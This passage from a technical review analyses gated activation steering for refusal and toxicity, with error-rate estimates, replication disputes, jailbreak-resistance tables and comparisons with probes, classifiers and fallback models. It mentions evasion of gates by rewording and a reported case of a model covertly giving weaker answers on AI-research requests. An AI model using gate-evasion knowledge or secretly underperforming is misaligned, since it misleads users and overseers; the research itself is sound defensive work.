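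t = (r − u) / (a − u)

Lee and colleagues published r, u and a for seven models under CAST, so the formula gives a rough estimate of how often each gate opened. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Estimated share caught by the gate | Harmless prompts refused | Estimated false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 90.7 | 83 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Danube 3 4B | 69.8 | 76 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
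| OLMo 7B | 86.2 | 82 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 88.2 | 83 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 83.3 | 81 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 83.3 | 78 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 86.7 | – | 3.2 | 0.3 |

(On the larger Qwen, always-on steering raised refusals of harmful prompts by less than four points, and the formula gives an impossible 159%.)

The gates' accuracy on harmful prompts varies much less than the final refusal rates. On six models, the gates caught 76% to 83% of harmful prompts, while refusal rates ranged from 70% to 91%. Much of that range comes from how often each model refuses without steering and from the strength of the steering vector. The small Qwen refused nearly half of the harmful prompts without steering, so it probably also refused about half of those the gate missed.

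With steering, OLMo refuses 6.0% of harmless prompts and Zephyr refuses 6.8%. OLMo already refused 5.2% without steering, whereas nearly all of Zephyr's refusals come from false triggers. A stricter threshold would therefore lower Zephyr's refusal rate but have almost no effect on OLMo's.

The estimates depend on the assumption about when the gate opens, and a gate may well open more often on blatant requests, which the model tends to refuse anyway. This hardly matters for the small Qwen, because always-on steering made it refuse every harmful prompt. The 83% is therefore exact for the prompts that it would otherwise have answered.

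A weak detector can lose most of the accuracy that steering could add. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests whether a model keeps or changes its first answer when a user challenges it. Steering Qwen3 4B towards keeping its answer cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. For the two effects to cancel, about two thirds of the first answers must have been right. A perfect gate, which steered only after right answers, would then have raised accuracy by about four points. The real gate, which predicted whether the first answer was right, raised it by at most 0.4 points.

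### When harmful requests are rare

With CAST, the small Qwen refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. The model refuses about 91 of the 100 harmful requests and 218 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 71% of its refusals are mistakes. If 10% are harmful instead, it refuses 907 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, and about 18% of its refusals are mistakes.

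| Harmful share of 10,000 requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 220 of 9,990 | 96% |
| 1% | 91 of 100 | 218 of 9,900 | 71% |
| 10% | 907 of 1,000 | 198 of 9,000 | 18% |
| 47%, as in the CAST test | 4,295 of 4,737 | 116 of 5,263 | 3% |

Steering should be credited only with the refusals it adds. Without it, this model would have refused 46 of the 100 harmful requests in the second row and none of the harmless ones. Steering therefore prevents about 45 harmful answers but causes 218 needless refusals, nearly five for each harmful answer prevented. The number of needless refusals would equal the number of harmful answers prevented if about 4.7% of requests were harmful. An operator might still accept this trade-off, but it isn't obvious from a refusal rate of 2.2%.

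The 2.2% is uncertain because it is based on 11 refusals among 500 prompts. A 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 3.9%, which would mean roughly 120 to 390 needless refusals in the second row.

### Errors that accumulate over tokens

CAST normally checks each prompt once. A gate that decides at every token has many more chances to err. If it wrongly opens on 0.1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in an answer of 1,000 tokens is

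1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

To bring that down to 1%, the gate could err on only about one token in 100,000.

Errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, because the tokens share a context. If the gate wrongly steered the same 0.1% of tokens but in runs of 20, only about 5% of answers would contain an error, though the average would still be one wrongly steered token per answer.

The damage then depends on how long steering lasts. DSAS would partially steer the affected tokens and then stop, so one isolated error may change nothing. CAST's gate stays open once it fires, so it would steer the rest of the answer. With a gate like this, the 63% is the share of answers that steering would disturb.

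Repeated checks also reduce misses. If a harmful answer has 50 telltale tokens and the gate has only a 10% chance of detecting each one, it has a 99.5% chance of detecting at least one, again if the errors are independent. However, the model may write part of the harmful answer before the gate detects anything.

### Thresholds and calibration

CAST's grid search picks the threshold with the highest F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and F1 depends on the ratio of the two. The table compares the small Qwen's rates, treated as a gate's error rates, with those of a hypothetical gate with a stricter threshold.

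| Harmful prompts caught | False triggers | F1, half of prompts harmful | F1, 1% of prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.7% | 2.2% | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The search would choose the looser threshold, but by the same measure the stricter one is much better on the mix of inputs an operator might face in practice.

The right threshold also depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, steering is worth it when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false trigger:

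p · (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) · (cost of a false trigger)

If a miss is 20 times as costly, the gate should open whenever p is above 1/21, or 4.8%.

This rule needs a calibrated gate, one whose value of 0.9 means that nine in ten such inputs really are harmful. A probe learns its probabilities from the mix in its training data, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained theirs on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In use, toxic text may be much rarer. If only the mix changes, the correct odds are

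real odds = gate's odds × (odds of toxic text in use) / (odds of toxic text in training)

A gate value of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of text in deployment is toxic, the real odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. A soft gate would therefore apply 90% of the push to text that is probably harmless. For a hard gate to open at a real probability of 4.8%, it needs a threshold of 0.83.

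Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that their gates were well calibrated on comments held out from training. That is a useful check for overfitting, but good calibration on one mix of comments doesn't carry over to a different mix.

### Why replications of CAST disagree

Sheng and colleagues ran CAST as a baseline for AlphaSteer, and all three models they steered with it scored zero on both mathematics tests. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, solves 96 of 100 GSM8K problems without steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran CAST on a model of the same size from the same Qwen family and found no loss on MMLU, where the model scored 74.27% with steering and 74.19% without. Fereidouni and colleagues also found little damage.

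| Replication | The gate looks for | The vector pushes towards | Ordinary task | Unsteered → CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | malicious prompts | refusal | GSM8K, written solutions | 96 → 0 |
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | toxic text | non-toxic text | MMLU, multiple choice | 74.19 → 74.27 |
| Fereidouni and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | toxic text | non-toxic text | MMLU, probability of the right option | 0.586 → 0.570 |
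| Fereidouni and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | toxic text | non-toxic text | MMLU, probability of the right option | 0.539 → 0.550 |

Sheng and colleagues attribute the zero scores to false triggers, since the gate on Llama 3.1 8B opened on most mathematics problems. It probably opened on nearly all of them. The unsteered Llama solves 81% of GSM8K problems, so it would probably have solved at least one of the 100 test problems if the gate had stayed shut on more than about four.

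But false triggers can't be the whole explanation. When the same researchers added their own refusal vector to every input, Llama still solved 65 of the 100 GSM8K problems. A gate that always opened should do no worse than that with the same vector, so CAST's steering must have harmed performance more than their vector did.

The gate also opened far too often on everyday requests. CAST cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 31% on Llama, 27% on Qwen and 25% on Gemma. To cause these drops, the gate must have opened on at least 38%, 46% and 51% of these harmless instructions, respectively, even if every steered answer lost its comparison. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, CAST refused at most 7% of similar instructions.

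A badly fitted gate would explain this. CAST is very sensitive to its settings, and Sheng and colleagues had to find their own because Lee and colleagues published no harmfulness settings for any of these three models. The direction of the comparison may have added to the problem. On Llama, the gate opens when the similarity is below the threshold, so a mathematics problem may open it simply because it has little to do with the condition vector. Lee and colleagues didn't test mathematics, so their results can't rule out the same failure with their own settings.

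The high MMLU score is weak evidence that the gate worked. A refusal vector triggered by mistake can replace a solution with an apology, but steering away from toxic language may not change which of four options the model picks. In tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, always-on mean-difference steering lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by only about one point, to 73.05%. A gate that wrongly opened on every question would have had the same effect at that strength.

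The limits on side effects also protected the MMLU score by setting a minimum for it. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, CAST scored far above that minimum, so the limit doesn't explain the good result there. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, it scored 59.09%, just above the minimum of 59.0%.

The form of the answer also matters, because a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, while a GSM8K solution needs many correct steps in a row, all written under steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) argues more generally that constrained multiple-choice tests don't represent real use, where steering must work throughout a full response.

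*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) shows that always-on steering tuned on binary choices can affect written answers differently. The written answers moved in the intended direction for sycophancy but not consistently for refusal. Steering away from refusal lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the researchers steered. In 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a binary-choice test can't detect. The researchers removed these sets before scoring, so the averages leave out some of the worst results.

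An average score on written tests can also hide damage. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks and shortens their solutions. On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change on the easiest of five difficulty levels, fell by at most one or two points on the next three, and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Steering may have suppressed checks the model needed on hard problems, but the tests don't separate this from other effects.

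The answer format may therefore explain part of the disagreement over CAST, but the replications also differ in the vector, the gate and the choice of strength. Fereidouni and colleagues, for example, re-evaluate the gate at every token. Running the gate and refusal vector from the AlphaSteer comparison on MMLU, and the toxicity version on GSM8K, would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmark.

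### The cost of misses

A gate that rarely opens barely affects ordinary tasks, but it may also do little to change the target behavior. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST had an MMLU score of 53.07% and a perplexity of 14.83, compared with 53.08% and 14.81 without steering. But it lowered toxicity only from 18.53% to 14.07%, while always-on mean-difference steering lowered it to 4.51% within the same limits on side effects.

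CAST thus achieved about a third of the reduction that always-on steering did. It was also far from the limits, which allowed a perplexity of up to 15.55, so there was room to raise the strength if weak steering were the problem. Instead, the gate probably stayed shut on most of the text that needed steering, where raising the strength has no effect. CAST did better than always-on mean-difference steering on the two Qwen models, so this failure is specific to a particular gate on a particular model.

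Averages can also hide misses that cluster in one kind of prompt. The next table shows the percentage of attacks resisted before and after adding CAST, for four of the seven jailbreak families that Sheng and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 92 → 92 | 25 → 25 | 0 → 91 |
| AutoDAN | 48 → 51 | 2 → 27 | 5 → 74 |
| PAIR | 45 → 96 | 19 → 99 | 17 → 37 |
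| ReNeLLM | 28 → 96 | 4 → 100 | 8 → 80 |

On Qwen, CAST stopped nearly every PAIR and ReNeLLM attack but had no effect on AIM. The vector could produce refusals on this model, so the gate probably missed AIM. On Gemma, CAST helped a lot against AIM but only a little against PAIR. An operator therefore can't use results from one model to predict which prompts a gate will miss on another.

### Unfamiliar languages and topics, and harmless near misses

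A threshold suits the kind of prompts the designer used to choose it. In IBM's demonstration of a gate for legal questions, all eight scores lay between 0.030 and 0.042, and the gate opened below 0.038. The gate would never open if a new topic or language raised every score by 0.009, and it would always open if every score fell by 0.005. In both cases, the condition vector could still rank the prompts perfectly, and only the threshold would be wrong.

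A change of language can plausibly cause such a shift, since it alters the hidden states of both harmful and harmless prompts. For example, the thresholds for activation capping did not transfer from English to other languages on Qwen 3 32B. An operator can check for this without labelled data by counting how often the gate opens in each language. If it opens on 2% of English requests and 30% of Korean ones, the gap is probably not due to differences in users' intentions.

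Researchers usually use XSTest to test how gates handle harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lee and colleagues cite another over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench, but did not use it to test CAST. In the AlphaSteer comparison, CAST did fairly well on XSTest. The share of safe questions answered fell from 92.4% to 90.0% on Llama, from 97.2% to 93.6% on Qwen and from 82.0% to 76.4% on Gemma, or by 6, 9 and 14 of the 250 questions. Yet the same gates severely lowered every mathematics score. An XSTest question about killing a Python process tests whether a gate overreacts to violent words, not how it treats equations.

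A gate that scores well on XSTest may still err on other harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those on which Canesse and colleagues found severe over-refusal.

A gate's false-refusal rate depends on who the users are, because some groups send more near misses than others. Suppose steering causes a model to refuse 2% of plain harmless requests and 25% of near misses. If near misses make up 1% of 10,000 harmless requests, the model refuses about 223 of the 10,000. If they make up 30%, as they might at a security company or a poisons helpline, it refuses about 890.

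People can word harmful requests to avoid detection, so a miss rate measured on ordinary harmful prompts may be lower than the rate for a system under attack.

### What a fair test must report

The most useful addition to current practice would be to log whether the gate opened on each prompt, which takes little effort. Researchers could then report misses and false triggers directly instead of estimating them as above. Running the same prompts without steering and with steering always on would show what the vector does. For a soft gate, the log should contain the gate's individual values, since an average of 0.1 could mean a slight push on every token or a full push on a tenth of them.

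Claiming a lower false-trigger rate requires testing more harmless prompts. If a gate doesn't open on any of 500 harmless prompts, its true false-trigger rate could still be about 0.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false triggers. Operators can recalculate the totals for their own mix of requests if rates are reported separately for each kind of prompt, including near misses, mathematics, code, long documents and several languages. Some of these kinds should be left out of the data used to fit the gate, because users will send requests that its designer didn't anticipate.

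A test on ordinary tasks should include written answers as well as multiple choice, and report accuracy at each level of difficulty and the share of answers that never end. It should keep failed answers in the results and count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a model could score zero in mathematics by declining every problem or by getting them all wrong.

Comparisons between methods need to cover a range of thresholds as well as a range of strengths. Researchers should choose each method's settings on data they don't use for the final test, and put as much effort into tuning rival methods as their own. They should publish the condition data, layer, threshold and direction of the comparison for every gate, including the baselines'. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a result like CAST's zero in mathematics comes from the method or from one poor fit.

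Existing benchmarks cover only part of this question. According to Yang and colleagues, AxBench checks side effects only through instruction following and fluency. FaithSteer-BENCH tests capability and robustness to changed conditions, but at a single calibrated setting, so it doesn't trace a trade-off curve. SteerEval varies the kind of behaviour and how specific the concept is, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages. All four score the steered model's output, so a test of a gate would also need to record when the gate opened.

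## Gated steering compared with prompts, classifiers and separate models

Once a detector has recognised a kind of request, a program can steer the model by changing its hidden states, return a fixed refusal, add an instruction to the prompt or pass the request to another model. The last three are all simpler than steering, so an operator needs a reason to choose it.

### One medical question, four designs

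Suppose a user asks a legal assistant whether ibuprofen is safe after a glass of wine. A gate for legal questions checks the prompt's hidden states and finds no match.

With a fixed refusal, the program stops there and returns "I can only help with legal questions." The reply is instant, and the operator knows its wording in advance. But if the gate mistakes "Can my employer ask for my medical records?" for a non-legal question, the user gets the same refusal.

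The program can instead add an instruction telling the model to decline and suggest who could help, and the model might recommend a pharmacist. Putting the instruction after the question adds only a few words to process, but putting it at the start means reprocessing the whole conversation, because the stored keys and values depend on earlier tokens. The model may not follow the instruction. But if the instruction begins "If this is not a legal question", the model can also correct a false trigger, because it processes the question about the employer as well.

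A second model trained for medicine could answer the ibuprofen question properly, but someone has to run that model as well, and it has to process the conversation from the beginning.

With steering, the program adds the refusal vector and the model writes its own refusal, which may not make sense. In the euro example from Lee and colleagues, the reason given in the refusal was that the request "is related to my capabilities".

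| Design | Access needed to act | Added delay | Added memory, 8B model | Reply | After a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | text | none | none | always the same | legal question refused |
| Added instruction | text | reading the instruction | small | fits the question | model may notice and answer |
| Second model | text | reading everything again | about 16 GB | depends on the second model | wrong specialist answers |
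| Steering | hidden states | almost none | about 74 KB | wording varies | legal question refused |

(The memory figures assume two bytes per number, a second model of the same size, and steering in nine layers.)

The first three designs also work with a detector that reads only text, so an operator can use them with a model that another company hosts. Steering requires write access to the model's hidden states.

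### Steering against prompting

Lee and colleagues used CAST to confine a model to one domain. They compared it with a prompt, used without a detector, that told the model to answer in that domain and refuse everything else. CAST did better in most categories. The researchers argue that prompts give only weak, coarse control, and cite earlier research suggesting that a prompt can increase the content it is meant to prevent.

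The comparison is limited, though. The prompt's result appears only as an average line on a chart of how much refusals rose outside the permitted domain. A model that refused everything would score very well on that measure, so the chart can't show whether CAST or the prompt refused fewer legal questions.

Larger comparisons favour prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they make Gemma 2 models express it, using 500 concepts per setting. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is chance and the steering score is out of 2.

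| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best detectors, but its direction is nearly useless for steering. Difference of means is similarly better at detection than at steering. An operator could therefore detect a condition in the hidden states and respond with an instruction, using each approach for what it does well.

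The low detection score for principal components suggests that CAST may also detect conditions poorly, because it extracts its condition vectors in a similar way. But Wu and colleagues looked for narrow concepts with 144 training examples each, whereas CAST separates broad kinds of prompt and usually has thousands of examples.

Wu and colleagues gave steering an advantage over prompting by trying 14 strengths for every concept and keeping the best, while they tried each prompt only once. Later steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Steering LLMs?* reports that well-chosen SAE features come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token coefficients beat prompting on AxBench.

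Results depend heavily on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which divides each goal into three levels of specificity. For example, the broad goal might be to write more redundantly, the strategy to rephrase each point immediately, and the exact form to include "(i.e.,". A judge model rated the answers on how well they expressed the concept, their relevance and their fluency. The next table shows the combined scores, out of 4, averaged over three models and three domains (language, personality and sentiment).

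| Method | Broad goal | Strategy | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering nearly matches a plain prompt on broad goals, but the difference of means has almost no effect when the response must take an exact form. This helps to reconcile the results with those of Lee and colleagues, since refusing is a broad behaviour that a single direction can produce, while telling the user to ask a pharmacist is much more specific.

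Steering still outperforms prompting in some cases. On Gemma, RePS scored 3.48 for personality strategies, compared with 3.27 for the better prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering scored slightly higher than a prompted Llama 3.1 8B on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge.

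Steering may also be harder for a user to override, because the conversation contains no instruction to argue with. But the user can still try to word a request so that the gate does not trigger.

These larger tests compare ways of producing a behaviour when it is wanted. None of them included a gate or compared ways of leaving other requests unaffected.

### Probes as the first stage of a filter

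AI companies already use activation probes to detect misuse, but the systems they have described don't steer when a probe fires. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's filter for requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The filter then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted sum of the two scores:

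z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of all requests were wrongly flagged. CAST refused harmless prompts at far higher rates, but it covered a much broader range of harm.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The full system uses about one fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that checks every exchange. An earlier two-stage version without the probe had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but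 used eight times as much computation as the full system.

In 1,736 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did.

Two details of the probe's training would also suit token-level steering gates. The probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger it. The training loss also gives the most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so the probe doesn't have to label the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmful. DSAS, which learns from sentence averages, has no such mechanism.

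In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from harmless security questions. The table shows error rates in percent for two probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the requests.

| Detector | Coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in long documents missed | Attacks disguised in a story missed |
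|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Windowed probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack inside a long document, and CAST probably would too, because it also averages over the prompt. The windowed probe uses the highest score from any ten consecutive tokens, so the rest of a long document can't dilute it. It needed no long documents in its training data.

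A probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute that the language model does. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of requests where the probe was uncertain gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the model alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

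A steering gate could use either company's probe unchanged, but it would probably need a different threshold. At Anthropic's threshold, the second classifier clears about 99 of every 100 requests that the probe escalates. If the probe triggered steering directly, it would alter the replies to all 550 escalated requests, whereas the two-stage system refuses only five. One solution is to steer only when a separate classifier also flags the request, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to decide when to clamp.

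### Fallback models and trained alternatives

Anthropic also uses the second-model design. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests either goes to a less capable model or gets blocked. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to send requests that a safety classifier has blocked to the older Opus 4.8. With this fallback, a user whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, though one of somewhat lower quality.

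Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially had Claude Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The same objection would apply to partial steering, because users can't tell a slightly steered answer from the model's best effort, though they can recognise a refusal or a labelled fallback.

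MoGU, from Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoGU*, falls between steering and a second model. Du and colleagues train two sets of small weight changes, one that makes the model comply with everything and one that makes it refuse everything. In each layer, a router reads the hidden state and gives each variant a weight between 0 and 1. If f(h) is the layer's normal output and A(h) and B(h) are the changes from the compliant and refusing variants, the result is

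o = w_A · (f(h) + A(h)) + w_B · (f(h) + B(h))

which rearranges to

o = (w_A + w_B) · f(h) + w_A · A(h) + w_B · B(h)

When its two weights add up to 1, MoGU's mixture equals the normal output plus two gated pushes, so MoGU closely resembles input-adaptive steering. But separate networks produce the weights, which don't have to add up to 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, would also scale up the normal output by 30%. Training encourages weights of 1 and 0, which should limit this scaling on prompts similar to the training data. MoGU uses the mixture only for the first few tokens of the answer, and the original model generates the rest.

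Du and colleagues chose a router for MoGU because they expected a yes-or-no detector to flag too many harmless requests. In their tests, such a detector also missed harmful ones. On Falcon 7B, a text classifier cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 55.9% to zero on AdvBench, but left it at 23.5% on a second collection. A safety reminder in the prompt worked less well on AdvBench, where 45% still succeeded, but lowered the second rate to 18.5%. Du and colleagues report that MoGU keeps models both safe and useful. They couldn't compare it with CAST, which came out later. Its successor, *MoGU V2* (2025), builds the routing into the model more efficiently.

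Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method by Zou and colleagues, has no separate gate. It fine-tunes the model with a loss computed on its hidden states, which builds the defence into the weights. Operators have no threshold to set and no extra step to run at inference, but changing what the model blocks requires retraining.

### When steering is worth the trouble

Steering can be applied at different strengths, which suits behaviours such as toxicity, where steering a few words slightly may be better than refusing or starting again. It also needs no second model. An operator who already has the vectors can change a threshold or combine two conditions in minutes, which is faster than retraining but slower than editing an instruction.

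However, gated steering requires access to the model's internals, and the operator can't know in advance what a steered model will write. All four designs need tests of the detector. Unlike a fixed refusal, steering also needs tests of the vector, layers and strength, which the operator has to repeat whenever the model changes.

None of the comparisons above uses the same detector for every design. Lee and colleagues gave a detector to CAST but not to the prompt they compared it with, and the company filters refuse rather than steer. A direct test would run one gate on a fixed set of requests, try all four responses each time the gate opened, and score the replies to both correctly and wrongly flagged requests.

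For the legal assistant, the evidence favours a gate that adds an instruction to the prompt, because the reply should be specific and the model may catch the gate's mistakes. Steering becomes more attractive if the model often ignores instructions or users repeatedly persuade it to abandon them.
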